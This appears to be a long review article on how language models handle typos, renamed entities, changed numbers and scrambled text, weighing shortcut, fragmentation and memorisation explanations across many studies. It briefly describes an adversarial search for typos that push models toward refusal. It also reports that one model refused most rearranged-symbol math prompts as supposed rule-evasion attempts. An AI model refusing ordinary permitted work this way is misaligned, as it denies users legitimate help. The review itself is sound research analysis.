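A failure on the typo alone supports neither diagnosis, because both models might fail, and so might one that reasons well but misreads the word. Passing the typo test is also weak evidence, since a model that rebuilds "left" from its fragments can use the same shortcut as before. Experiments that change surface details in correctly spelled text are more informative, because most words stay whole and nothing is hard to read.

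### Changing a name

*A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) makes the shortcut argument testable. It defines a model as having token bias if changing some of a problem's words, but not its logic, shifts the model's answers in a predictable direction. Many of the paper's problems imitate a famous one that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published in 1983. In that problem, Linda is 31, outspoken and concerned about social justice, and people must judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. They tend to choose the second option, although it cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

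Jiang and colleagues gave nine models 500 new problems of this kind, each with one worked example in the prompt. The example was either the Linda problem or the same problem about someone called Bob. If the name is irrelevant, the problems that a model solves only with Linda should be about as numerous as those it solves only with Bob. If these two numbers are n₁₂ and n₂₁, the test statistic is

z = (n₂₁ − n₁₂) / √(n₂₁ + n₁₂),

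and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. For GPT-4 Turbo the numbers were 110 and 13, which gives −97/√123, or −8.7.

| Model | Solved only with Linda | Solved only with Bob | Net loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 286 | 18 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 253 | 18 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 110 | 13 | 19.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 157 | 73 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 | −0.8 |

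Each model answered with and without an instruction to think step by step, and the loss was significant in 16 of the 18 comparisons. GPT-4o lost nothing when it answered directly but lost 8.4 points when it reasoned step by step.

These answers depended on a detail that should not matter, and fragmentation is an unlikely cause because both names are short and common. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models are not genuine reasoners. But with Linda, the models solved hundreds of problems that they failed with Bob, so they were able to pick the right option. The famous name probably made them more likely to apply the rule about probabilities, because so much text about Linda explains it. The failures with Bob therefore look more like a failure to apply a skill than a lack of it.

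Another of their experiments can be read the same way. Without worked examples, out of 400 problems, GPT-4o failed 360 that it solved once the researchers replaced the tempting detail with an irrelevant one. With three worked examples, this happened on only one problem, and the model's accuracy was close to 100%. However, the correct answer to these problems is always the shorter option, so the model may have learned a new shortcut from the examples.

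Jiang and colleagues write that celebrity names misled the models in every test, but their table shows a significant effect in 19 of the 54 tests. The puzzles also mislead people, so failing them does not distinguish a pattern-matching model from a person who reasons carelessly.

### Changing the numbers

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark by Mirzadeh and colleagues, applies the same idea to arithmetic. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, then filled each in 50 ways to produce 5,000 new problems. The 25 models they tested did consistently worse on the new problems than on the originals, and they took this as evidence that the models did not really reason.

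Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. After accounting for some templates being harder than others, they found a significant difference in only 8. Chance alone would produce about one, so the effect is real in some models. It may also exist in some of the other 12. With only 100 original problems, the standard error of a score near 80% is 4 points, so the test could easily miss a true loss of a few points.

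The new problems also contain larger numbers. To measure this, Długosz and colleagues added up the logarithms of the numbers in each question:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n).

The pencil problem uses the numbers 15, 5 and 3, so γ is 1.18 + 0.70 + 0.48 = 2.36. If Maria had 150 pencils, gave away 50 and lost 30, γ would be 5.36, because each number has one more digit. When the researchers controlled for γ, the difference between old and new problems was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Those four may have had trouble with larger numbers rather than with unfamiliar problems.

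The researchers then changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt to find out why the eight models failed. Phi-2 no longer lost accuracy when it could write a short program instead of doing the sums itself, which suggests that its weakness was arithmetic. Llama-3-8B often gave no answer when the format was unfamiliar. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. After the retest, a shortcut is therefore the leading explanation for two of the 20 models, all of which are older and have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

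### Rare and common text

A model might also do worse on unfamiliar text for reasons other than shortcuts. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that models trained to predict the next word tend to do better on probable text, even in tasks where probability should not matter. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks, including ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet.

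| GPT-4's task | What varied | Probable version | Improbable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | The correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | The variant of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encode text in a shift cipher | The text to encode | 21% | 11% |

In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet. When the shift was 12, which is over a hundred times rarer, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

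The wrong answer is fluent English with a similar shape to the right one. Someone reading a badly smudged page makes the same kind of guess, using the few legible letters and filling in the rest with what they expect. A model that guesses this way has not necessarily memorised anything, and it may follow the procedure correctly when the evidence is clearer.

McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the input mattered less than the probability of the output. A typo makes a word problem a less probable input without making its answer any more unusual, so on their account it should do less harm than an unusual answer. However, their figures come from models that are now several generations old, and the cipher text they tested is much stranger than a few typos.

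### Extra sentences and missing questions

In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant sentences into GSM8K problems without changing the original wording or numbers. Some of the added sentences contained numbers ("He runs 60 meters each sprint.") and others didn't ("He keeps running to exercise."). The heaviest version had twice as many irrelevant sentences as original ones. In a separate test, they deleted the last sentence of each problem, which usually contains the question.

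| Model | Original | Heaviest, no numbers | Heaviest, with numbers | Question deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4 | 96.7 | 93.9 | 35.2 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 | 90.2 | 67.3 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.0 | 66.3 | 48.3 | 27.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.5 | 39.6 | 12.0 | 20.2 |

The small models apparently tried to use any number they saw, as expected if they were relying on a shortcut, while o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2025, lost only 3.5 points. The comparison between sentences with and without numbers is not quite fair, because those with numbers came from other GSM8K problems and so sound like part of a word problem, while the others came from a list of 20 general statements.

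The results in the last column are harder to explain. Sun, Dai and colleagues suggest that a model that answers correctly when the question is missing may have memorised the problem. But some missing questions are easy to guess. One of their examples describes a man who buys a house, pays for repairs and sees its value rise, and most readers would expect a question about his profit. The researchers did not check how often a person could guess the missing question.

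The scores fit fairly well with the idea that models guess the missing question. All 13 models, which come from five companies and range from 1.5 billion parameters to the largest commercial systems, score between 30% and 40% of their original score without the question. If about a third of GSM8K problems have an obvious question, every model should solve about a third of the problems it can normally solve. If the models were recalling memorised problems instead, this share would probably vary more between models with different training data, although popular problems may have reached all of them.

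*How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines a related test, in which a model has to complete a benchmark problem given only its beginning. Such tests miss some memorised problems and flag some that the model has not memorised. A better control for the deleted questions would be problems written after the models' training ended. If models also got a third of those right, memory would not be needed to explain the result.

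### Remembered test questions

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions appeared in a model's training text. Contamination is common enough to take seriously. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which Zhang and colleagues wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, and most models did significantly worse on them than on the originals. It also warns that such gaps in scores are an unreliable measure of contamination, because training on reworded copies of test questions is enough to raise scores on the originals.

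A model may also have stored a question without using it. *Excess Separability* (2026) adopts Magar and Schwartz's distinction between memorisation, where the model has stored the question, and exploitation, where the stored question changes its answer. Only exploitation could explain why a typo lowers the score, because the typo would have to stop the model from using a remembered answer.

A typo may not stop a model from recalling a memorised answer. According to *LogitTrace* (2025), contamination can still affect results after a question has been reworded or translated. If a remembered answer can survive translation, it can probably survive "lfet" for "left". A model that has memorised a benchmark might therefore lose little accuracy from typos, while one that has not might lose a lot because it misreads the questions, so the size of the loss is poor evidence either way. *Benchmark Contamination*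 (2026) lists sensitivity to small changes among the easiest checks to run for contamination, but a check based on typos would need a way to rule out misreading.

Changing a number gives a clearer result. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) takes problems that a model can answer without writing out its reasoning and changes one number in each slightly, so that a remembered answer is wrong.

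Zhu and colleagues' typo experiment accidentally includes a version of this test. When a letter swap affected a number, only 23% of previously correct answers still matched the original answer key, compared with 67% when the swaps affected no numbers. A model reciting remembered answers would still have matched the key. The four models mostly did not, so their answers usually depended on the numbers they were given. They could still have used a shortcut to choose the operation, such as subtracting whenever "left" appears.

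### Scrambled competition problems

Newer models have done much better on tests with heavily altered text. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and altered each in 13 ways. They kept the numbers and the answer, and explained the rule in the prompt where the text needed decoding. In one version, words swap meanings with their opposites, so "most" stands for "least". Others reverse the order of the words, interleave two problems, or write the text along a zigzag.

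On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two smaller open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost 53% and 47%. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but mainly because it refused most prompts with rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to get around its rules.

All eight models performed fairly well when the wording was changed, such as by using opposites. These changes should have lowered their scores if they had depended on the familiar phrasing of mathematics problems. The open models did worst on changes to the order or layout of the text. About half of the 13 alterations break up words by rearranging their letters, and some open models scored zero on two of these.

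The open models' reasoning may be overfitted to standard formatting, as Golikov and colleagues say, but their wrong answers don't establish this. The models had to decode each problem before solving it, so a wrong answer could come from a failure to decode rather than a failure to reason. An answer also counted as wrong if the model didn't finish it within 32,000 tokens. GPT-5.4's success isn't conclusive evidence of reasoning either. These competition problems had been public for some time, and once the model had decoded one, it could have used a remembered solution just as it could with the original text.

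In a further experiment, the researchers left the text of the problems unaltered and asked the models to solve several unrelated problems in a row. All the open models, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem. That problem had not changed, so an irrelevant change to a prompt can lower accuracy even if the model does not depend on surface patterns in the question.

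### Typos in words chosen to do harm

If a model depends on a few cue words, typos in those words should do far more damage than typos elsewhere. Sun and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in BERT using film reviews. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to reasoning tasks and larger models in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*.

Their program looks for typos that make a model more likely to reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." It works in rounds:

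1. Calculate which words in the question most affect the probability of that reply.
2. Make a batch of copies, each with one random typo in one of those words.
3. Keep the copy that makes the reply most probable, and start again from there.

The typos are wrong keystrokes, doubled letters, missing letters and extra spaces. This table gives average accuracy over GSM8K, MMLU and BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

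| Model | Clean | Four random typos | Four selected typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1 | 47.5 | 38.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 45.3 | 45.0 | 37.0 |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.8 | 49.2 | 40.1 |

Selected typos lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 2.6 points for random typos. On GSM8K alone, one selected typo lowered its accuracy from 43.7% to 38.6%, and eight lowered it to 19.2%.

Some of this gap would appear even in a model without shortcuts, because anyone who solves a problem properly needs its important words. The words that the program changed most often in GSM8K, relative to how common they are, included "many", "each", "total" and "two", which a careful reader also needs. Zhu and colleagues found that typos in the relevant part of a problem lowered scores by 21.0 points and typos in an irrelevant part by only 2.5, and some of that difference would also appear without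 shortcuts.

Searching for harmful typos also exaggerates the damage. Suppose any single typo has a 5% chance of turning a right answer wrong, for no systematic reason. A program that tries 20 typos per question will then find a harmful one for 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of questions. The search by Sun and colleagues worked much like this, since it stopped as soon as BERT changed its answer. Gan and colleagues searched less directly, because they selected typos for causing refusals rather than wrong answers, but they still picked the worst of many typos.

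The typos that the program selected most often don't look much like attacks on a cue word. The most common was an extra space, and an extra space between two words leaves both correctly spelled. But it gives the model an unusual sequence of tokens, and Gan and colleagues suggest that repeated spaces are rare in training text. That explanation is closer to the fragmentation account than to the shortcut account. Other typos changed the meaning. In one question, "Time-bound" became "Tie-bound", which is a different answer option. The program never doubled a digit, but Gan and colleagues don't mention any rule that kept other kinds of typo out of numbers.

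Typos chosen to mislead one model also harmed others. Four typos chosen to mislead Mistral-7B lowered the GSM8K score of Vicuna-33B from 38.2% to 26.4% and that of ChatGPT from 72% to 62%. GPT-4's score fell less, from 88% to 84% on a sample of 100 questions. OpenAI's tokeniser differs from Mistral's, so the damage does not depend on how one particular tokeniser splits the words. The result is not evidence against fragmentation in general, though, because all of these tokenisers are likely to break a word such as "muxh" into pieces.

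Sun and colleagues also tested the typos they had selected for BERT on an older kind of classifier, which looks up one fixed vector for each whole word. A misspelled word usually has no vector there, so a typo has much the same effect as deleting the word. One typo lowered this classifier's accuracy from 85.4% to 79.0%, a loss of about 6 points, compared with about 23 for BERT. If BERT had merely lost a cue, its loss should have been closer to 6 points. The rest of BERT's loss could come from misleading fragments, such as "ins", "pi" and "rd" for "inspird", or from the typos having been tailored to BERT.

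A fairer test of whether a model depends on a particular word would replace that word with a correctly spelled synonym. If replacing "inspire" with "motivate" lowers accuracy as much as misspelling it as "inspird" does, the model depended on the exact word. If only the misspelling lowers accuracy, the model had trouble recognising the word.

### Misspelled and reworded versions of the same problems

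Golsefid (2026) made a similar comparison with whole problems in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*. The study used misspelled, reworded and otherwise altered versions of the 100 original GSM8K problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Automatic checks rejected versions that changed the quantities or the meaning.

Scores on altered problems weight each problem by the share of its text that was changed. If a model solves a problem with 10% of its text changed and fails one with 30% changed, its plain accuracy is 50%, but its weighted score is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%.

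| Model | Clean accuracy | Reworded, weighted | Misspelled, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 96.5 | 98.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3 | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3 | 86.7 | 85.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3 | 68.5 | 47.2 |

Misspelling the problems lowered the accuracy of Phi-4-mini, a small open model, by 25 points, while rewording them lowered it by only 4. Rewording removes the familiar phrasing of a problem at least as thoroughly as typos do, so if the model had depended on that phrasing, rewording should have hurt it badly too. This is good evidence that Phi-4-mini doesn't depend on exact wording, and that its failures on misspelled text are more likely to come from difficulty in reading the words. The result doesn't rule out a looser shortcut, such as subtracting after any common word for what remains. "Remaining" would trigger that shortcut just as "left" does, but "remaniing"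 might not.

Golsefid did not put typos into the reworded problems. Adding typos to problems with new numbers would test the role of memory in the same way. Suppose a model scores 80% on well-known problems and 72% on new versions, and typos lower the first score to 70%. If typos lower scores by blocking remembered answers, the score on the new versions might fall only to 70%, because there are few remembered answers to block. If typos make the problems harder to read, that score should also fall by about 10 points, to around 62%.

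The same study suggests that a model can resist typos without understanding the question. Some of its questions have no answer because they rest on an impossible premise, such as Maria giving away more pencils than she had. Misspelling did not harm o4-mini at all, but the model pointed out the problem in fewer than one in ten of these questions and calculated an answer to the rest. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini did no better. Phi-4-mini, by far the worst at misspelled text, noticed the problem in 47% of them. Golsefid asked every model for a final number, which may have encouraged them to calculate, but with the same instruction all four models objected to more than 90% of questions that left out essential information.

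## What spelling repair, step-by-step reasoning and training on noisy text reveal

Researchers have tried several remedies for misspelled prompts. These act on different parts of the problem, so whether a remedy works is evidence about what went wrong. A spelling checker gives the model ordinary words, and so ordinary tokens, but it cannot detect that a typo changed 15 pencils to 51. Step-by-step reasoning leaves the tokens as they are but lets the model work out what they mean. Training on oddly split words changes how a model handles fragments without showing it any misspellings.

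### Correcting the prompt before the model answers

Zhu and colleagues tried four ways to recover the accuracy that Llama-3.1-8B lost when 10% of the words contained typos. They ran a spelling checker, warned the model that the prompt might contain noise, asked the model to rewrite the prompt (self-repair), and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite it instead. They report the share of the lost accuracy that each remedy recovered, which the table converts into correct answers gained or lost per 100 questions.

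| | BoolQ, keyboard noise | BoolQ, letter swaps | GSM8K, keyboard noise | GSM8K, letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers lost to typos | 10 | 10 | 16 | 14 |
| Spelling checker | +3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Warning about noise | −15 | −8 | −4 | −7 |
| Self-repair | −60 | −62 | +8 | 0 |
| Answers lost to typos (separate questions) | 7 | 8 | 21 | 20 |
| Rewriting by the 70B model | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

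With 100 questions per cell, differences of a few answers could be chance. But self-repair lowered accuracy on BoolQ from 73% to 13%, which is too large a drop to be chance. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the model rewriting parts of the passage that the question depended on. However, BoolQ questions have yes or no answers, so a model without the passage would still be right about half the time. A score of 13% suggests that many replies contained no usable yes or no, perhaps because the rewriting had removed the question. If so, the drop would be due to a fault in the procedure and would reveal little about typos.

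The 70B model's rewrites of GSM8K questions recovered none of the 21 answers that the smaller model had lost. Yet the 70B model could evidently read most misspelled words, because keyboard noise lowered its own GSM8K score by between one and five points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that correcting the spelling does not restore the tokens that the reasoning depends on. This is odd, because a correctly spelled word gets its usual tokens automatically. Either the rewrites were poor, or the noise did damage that correct spelling does not fix, such as changing a number. The paper doesn't report how many words the 70B model restored. If it restored most of them, the result is evidence against the fragmentation account.

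Zhu and colleagues did measure this for their own repair program, which was given only the damaged text. It flagged words that were rare, that a small language model assigned low probability, or that the tokeniser had split into unusually many pieces. It replaced each flagged word with the most frequent dictionary word within two edits.

The detector worked fairly well, with an F1 score between 0.77 and 0.81, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 using fragmentation alone. F1 combines the share of damaged words the detector found with the share of its flags that were right. The replacements were less accurate, restoring the original word in 67% of cases, or 70% for a more cautious version.

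Zhu and colleagues tested four models on GSM8K and BoolQ and found no significant gain from spelling repair in any of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. A program that restores about two thirds of the damaged words should still have helped. Llama-3.1-8B scored 42.0% on GSM8K with swaps in 10% of the words and 54.2% with swaps in 5%, so restoring only half the damaged words should have gained it about 12 points, if all damaged words mattered equally.

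They suggest that a fluent wrong word misleads a model more than a fragment, which looks wrong. They also point out that their detector cannot catch a changed number, because 51 is as valid as 15. Changed numbers are a clear case of lost information, and they would explain why restoring most of the words improved arithmetic so little. The sample of 100 questions per combination could also have been too small to show a moderate gain.

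### Restoring the original tokens

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that restoring the exact tokens of the clean text was bound to recover accuracy, since it recreates the clean prompt. They still argue that the model's reasoning must be intact, because the right tokens would not have helped if typos had damaged the reasoning and not the input.

This rules out only the possibility that a typo keeps harming reasoning after it is corrected, which nobody proposes. A model that solved the clean problem by a shortcut would also recover once the typo was corrected, as explained in the first section.

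Correcting only part of the prompt would be more informative. An experimenter could correct the numbers and leave the words misspelled, then do the reverse. If correcting the numbers restored most of the accuracy, the models had mainly been solving altered problems. If correcting the words restored it, the models had either misread them or missed a cue.

### Rewriting a question full of invisible characters

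Self-repair has worked much better on another kind of damage. To stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots, Zhuo and colleagues inserted an invisible character, drawn at random from a set of 256, after every character of a question. People see normal text, but the model receives "the" as six tokens, three of which are noise.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without its extended reasoning mode, scored 94.1% on clean GSM8K problems and 43.4% on the altered ones. Splitting clean text into single letters had lowered this model's score by less than three points, so most of the drop came from inserting characters rather than splitting the words. Telling the model to remove the meaningless characters before solving the problem raised its score to 66.0%. Showing it one worked example of this clean-up raised the score to 78.8%.

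To find out why, Zhuo and colleagues sorted the replies by whether the model wrote a clean copy of the problem before solving it. The table shows how common each kind of reply was and, in brackets, how often it led to the right answer.

| Prompt | Correct copy | Faulty copy | No copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 22.4% (93% right) | 44.9% (28% right) | 32.7% (33% right) |
| Told to clean the text | 82.2% (76% right) | 17.2% (28% right) | 0.5% (none right) |
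| One worked example | 87.5% (85% right) | 12.4% (40% right) | 0.1% (none right) |

Zhuo and colleagues report that, without instructions, replies that included a copy, correct or faulty, were right 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for replies without one. The whole advantage came from correct copies, since replies with a faulty copy were right slightly less often than replies with none.

A correct copy might also just mean that the question was easy enough for the model to both read and solve. The changes between prompts are better evidence that copying helps. With the instruction, 158 problems, about 12% of the test, went from a wrong answer without a copy to a right answer with a correct one. Llama-3.1-70B rarely made a copy unprompted and scored 10.0%. After one example, it always made one and scored 50.8%. However, the example also showed the models what the noise looked like, which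 may have helped by itself.

The sorting is somewhat rough. Qwen3-30B-A3B helped classify its own replies, and a reply that translated the problem straight into Chinese counted as having no copy. The model's instructions were in Chinese, so some replies in the last column may have contained a clean Chinese version of the problem.

The models did not seem to clean the text by a mechanical rule such as "skip every second character". They wrote "the" as one ordinary token instead of copying t, h and e one at a time, even when the worked example used single letters. A mechanical rule would also work at any length, but putting a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem cut the score on text with the invisible characters from 43.4% to 5.2%, while barely affecting clean text. Zhuo and colleagues infer that the network had already recovered much of the meaning before it wrote the copy, which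 agrees with the evidence that models rebuild words internally. Writing the words out presumably helps because later steps can use the clean version.

### Why the same remedy fails on ordinary typos

Invisible characters leave every letter and digit intact and in order, so deleting them restores the exact question. Correcting typos can require guessing, because "losr" could mean "lost" or "lose", and if 15 has become 51, there may be no sign of an error. Rewriting the text to fix typos can also introduce mistakes into the correct words around them.

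There is also less to gain. Suppose a correct copy leads to the right answer with probability a, a faulty copy with probability b, and an answer without rewriting is right with probability c. Rewriting then pays only if the share of correct copies is higher than

(c − b) / (a − b).

For the invisible characters, Qwen's figures with the instruction give a threshold of (0.43 − 0.28) / (0.76 − 0.28), or 31%. In Zhu and colleagues' repair tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 81% on clean GSM8K problems and 65% with keyboard noise. If a faulty copy were as harmful there, the threshold would be (0.65 − 0.28) / (0.81 − 0.28), or 70%. The real value of b for typos is unknown, but a model that already handles most of the text clearly has to edit much more accurately before editing helps.

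Success with the invisible characters shows that Qwen's failures were not due to a lack of arithmetic skill. It is still unclear whether Qwen solved the cleaned problems by reasoning or by a shortcut, because cleaning restores the familiar wording as well as the meaning.

### Step-by-step reasoning with ordinary typos

Models can also reason through a misspelled question without rewriting it first. GPT-4o, answering 100 GSM8K questions directly, got 42 right on clean text and 40 with letter swaps. When Zhu and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, it got 90 right on clean text, 86 with keyboard noise and 70 with letter swaps. Reasoning added 30 right answers on the swapped text, but the gap between clean and swapped text grew from 2 answers to 20. They conclude that reasoning does not repair the damage, although the model also had fewer right answers to lose when it answered directly.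 Reasoning does not always help. GPT-5.4's average score on misspelled text was lower with its reasoning mode on.

A much larger test used Korean, where typos can occur inside a written syllable. The syllable 감 ("gam") is a block of three letters, and dropping the last one leaves 가 ("ga"), also a valid syllable. Other typos leave stray letters between the blocks. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* put such errors into 5% to 25% of the syllables in KMMLU, a set of 35,030 multiple-choice exam questions, and left the answer options intact. Accuracy fell by up to 10.0 points. Deleting spaces, which changes the tokens but keeps every letter, barely affected accuracy.

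The researchers then compared remedies on four models. The table shows the change each remedy produced, in percentage points. The typo columns are averages over the four kinds of error that affect letters.

| Model | Clean score | Warning, typos | Automatic correction, typos | Reasoning, clean | Reasoning, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 41.9 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 47.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +2.5 | +3.2 |
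| A.X-3.1-Light | 49.5 | +0.7 | −1.2 | +7.6 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5 | −0.9 | −0.3 | +3.2 | +1.4 |

As in English, warnings and correction helped little. The correction program turned one badly damaged question about "accounting information" into a fluent question about "information". Warnings can also do harm unrelated to reading misspelled text. On a Korean mathematics test, a warning lowered Qwen3-4B's score on clean problems from 34.0% to 18.0%.

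Step-by-step reasoning was the only remedy that helped consistently, but three of the four models gained more from it on clean questions than on misspelled ones. Most of the benefit therefore comes from solving problems better in general rather than from repairing typos.

In the Korean study, a simple classifier could also detect typos from a model's hidden states. Given a clean question and a misspelled one, it scored the misspelled one as more likely to contain a typo 91% to 94% of the time, even for kinds of error it hadn't been trained on. The study then used the classifier to switch on reasoning only when a typo seemed likely. This cut the average length of the output by about 37% compared with reasoning on every question, and kept much of the gain on misspelled text.

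They then took 7,311 questions that all four models answered correctly without typos, so any gain on the misspelled copies had to be recovery from typos. At the highest typo rate, applying reasoning to the questions the classifier chose gave 0.8 to 2.3 points more than applying it to the same number of randomly chosen questions. At the lowest rate, there was almost no difference. Reasoning seems to help particularly with visibly damaged questions, but the effect is small.

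In one successful reply, Qwen3-4B wrote that the question was full of typos, worked out that it asked which option was not an input device, and picked the right one. In another, a model listed the quantities from a surveying problem, correcting a misspelled word as it did so, and solved the problem without rewriting the whole question. The researchers selected these examples because the models succeeded, so the examples do not show how often either method works.

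### Training on different splits of the same word

If the fragmentation account is right, and models fail because they are rarely trained on words split into pieces, then training them on more words split this way should make typos less harmful.

*BPE-Dropout* (2019) introduced a way to do this. The tokeniser keeps its list of merges, but at each step it ignores each available merge with probability p. It then applies the highest-ranked merge that remains, and stops when none remain. Setting p = 0 gives ordinary byte-pair encoding, and p = 1 leaves every word as single characters. Training usually uses p = 0.1, and the tokeniser returns to p = 0 when the model is in use.

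In the toy vocabulary, the merges are l + e, f + t and le + ft. With p = 0.1, the word "left" comes out like this:

| Tokens | How often |
|---|---|
| left | 80.2% |
| le, ft | 8.9% |
| le, f, t | 9.0% |
| l, e, ft | 0.9% |
| l, e, f, t | 1.0% |

The model still receives the whole word most of the time but also learns that the pieces mean the same thing. It never receives scrambled spellings such as "lfet", because the letters always stay in order. If this training protected a model from typos, it would have to do so by improving how the model handles fragments rather than by giving it practice with misspellings.

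Chai and colleagues applied the method to Mistral-7B, which they trained further on more than 100,000 questions about letters, such as finding the fourth letter of a word or the longest string that two words share. A dropout rate of 0.2 often gave better results than none, while rates of 0.6 and 0.8 made most results worse. Chai and colleagues suggest the higher rates needed longer training because they produce more varied splits.

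They present BPE-dropout as a remedy for the problems that tokenisation causes, including sensitivity to typos. However, they tested the retrained model only on the kinds of letter questions it was trained on. They also built misspelled versions of GSM8K and MMLU but do not report the retrained model's results on them, so the fragmentation account's prediction remains untested.

Later work also does not show that training on random splits helps with wrong letters. *StochasTok* (2025) found that randomly splitting tokens at any stage of training greatly improved letter-level skills, but it left harder tasks such as algebra to future work. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) tested whether such training helps with unusual splits of correctly spelled text. Random splits in pretraining alone gave no clear protection, but adding them during fine-tuning helped substantially.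 This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that most of the ability to answer oddly split instructions appears during instruction tuning.

### Training on damaged text

Tao and colleagues trained language models further on noisy text, which reduced how much 10% letter noise changed their next-token probabilities. The average change fell from 0.30 to 0.17 on a scale where 0 means no change.

Surprisingly, training on text with missing words made models' predictions on misspelled text just as steady as training on text with wrong letters did, giving 0.17 in both cases. Text with missing words contains no misspellings, and its remaining words keep their normal tokens, so the models trained on it had no practice in rebuilding misspelled words.

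One possible reason is that training with missing words makes a model rely less on any single word and more on the rest of the sentence. But the comparison has weaknesses. Tao and colleagues averaged over nine models for letter noise and six for missing words, and they compared both with the original models instead of models given the same amount of extra training on clean text. Steadiness also doesn't imply accuracy, since a model that ignored its input would be perfectly steady.

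Their results for models that turn sentences into vectors suggest the opposite. After training on pairs of clean and misspelled sentences, a BERT model kept 59% of its clean-text score under letter noise, up from 52%. The training helped only with letter noise, as one would expect if the model had learned about misspellings specifically.

Tao and colleagues also measured how accurately models labelled news by topic and film reviews by sentiment. They trained one copy of each model on clean instructions and another on instructions with letter noise.

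| Model and task | Clean text, standard → noisy training | 10% of letters wrong | 30% of letters wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, news | 67 → 68 | 67 → 69 | 46 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reviews | 90 → 87 | 79 → 77 | 57 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 76 → 72 | 76 → 73 | 61 → 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reviews | 91 → 91 | 83 → 88 | 55 → 74 |

They emphasise the gains of 13 and 19 points at the highest noise level and describe clean accuracy as preserved, but it fell by 3 or 4 points in two of the four cases. With 10% of letters wrong, which is already far more damage than one typo in ten words, noisy training helped in two cases and hurt in two. The large gains appear only when 30% of letters are wrong, which gives a five-letter word an 83% chance of containing an error. Neither task requires multi-step reasoning.

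Adding noise after a model has been trained is harder. In one attempt, accuracy fell to almost zero. With smaller updates, the models kept their accuracy on clean text but gained only 5 to 8 points on film reviews. Models that were already robust gained nothing. Tao and colleagues recommend adding the noise during instruction tuning. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), which disturbed between 25% and 100% of the training instructions, also concludes that adding noise at this stage may make models more resilient.

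Such gains could come from better word recovery, familiarity with particular errors or less reliance on cue words. Researchers could check for better word recovery by looking for the intended words in the hidden states before and after training. If the gain came from familiarity, a model trained on letter swaps would improve on swaps but not on keyboard noise. Less reliance on cue words should also help with correctly spelled questions, such as the version of the pencil problem in which Maria's brother gives her five pencils. A model that had only learned to read "lfet" as "left" would still subtract in that version.
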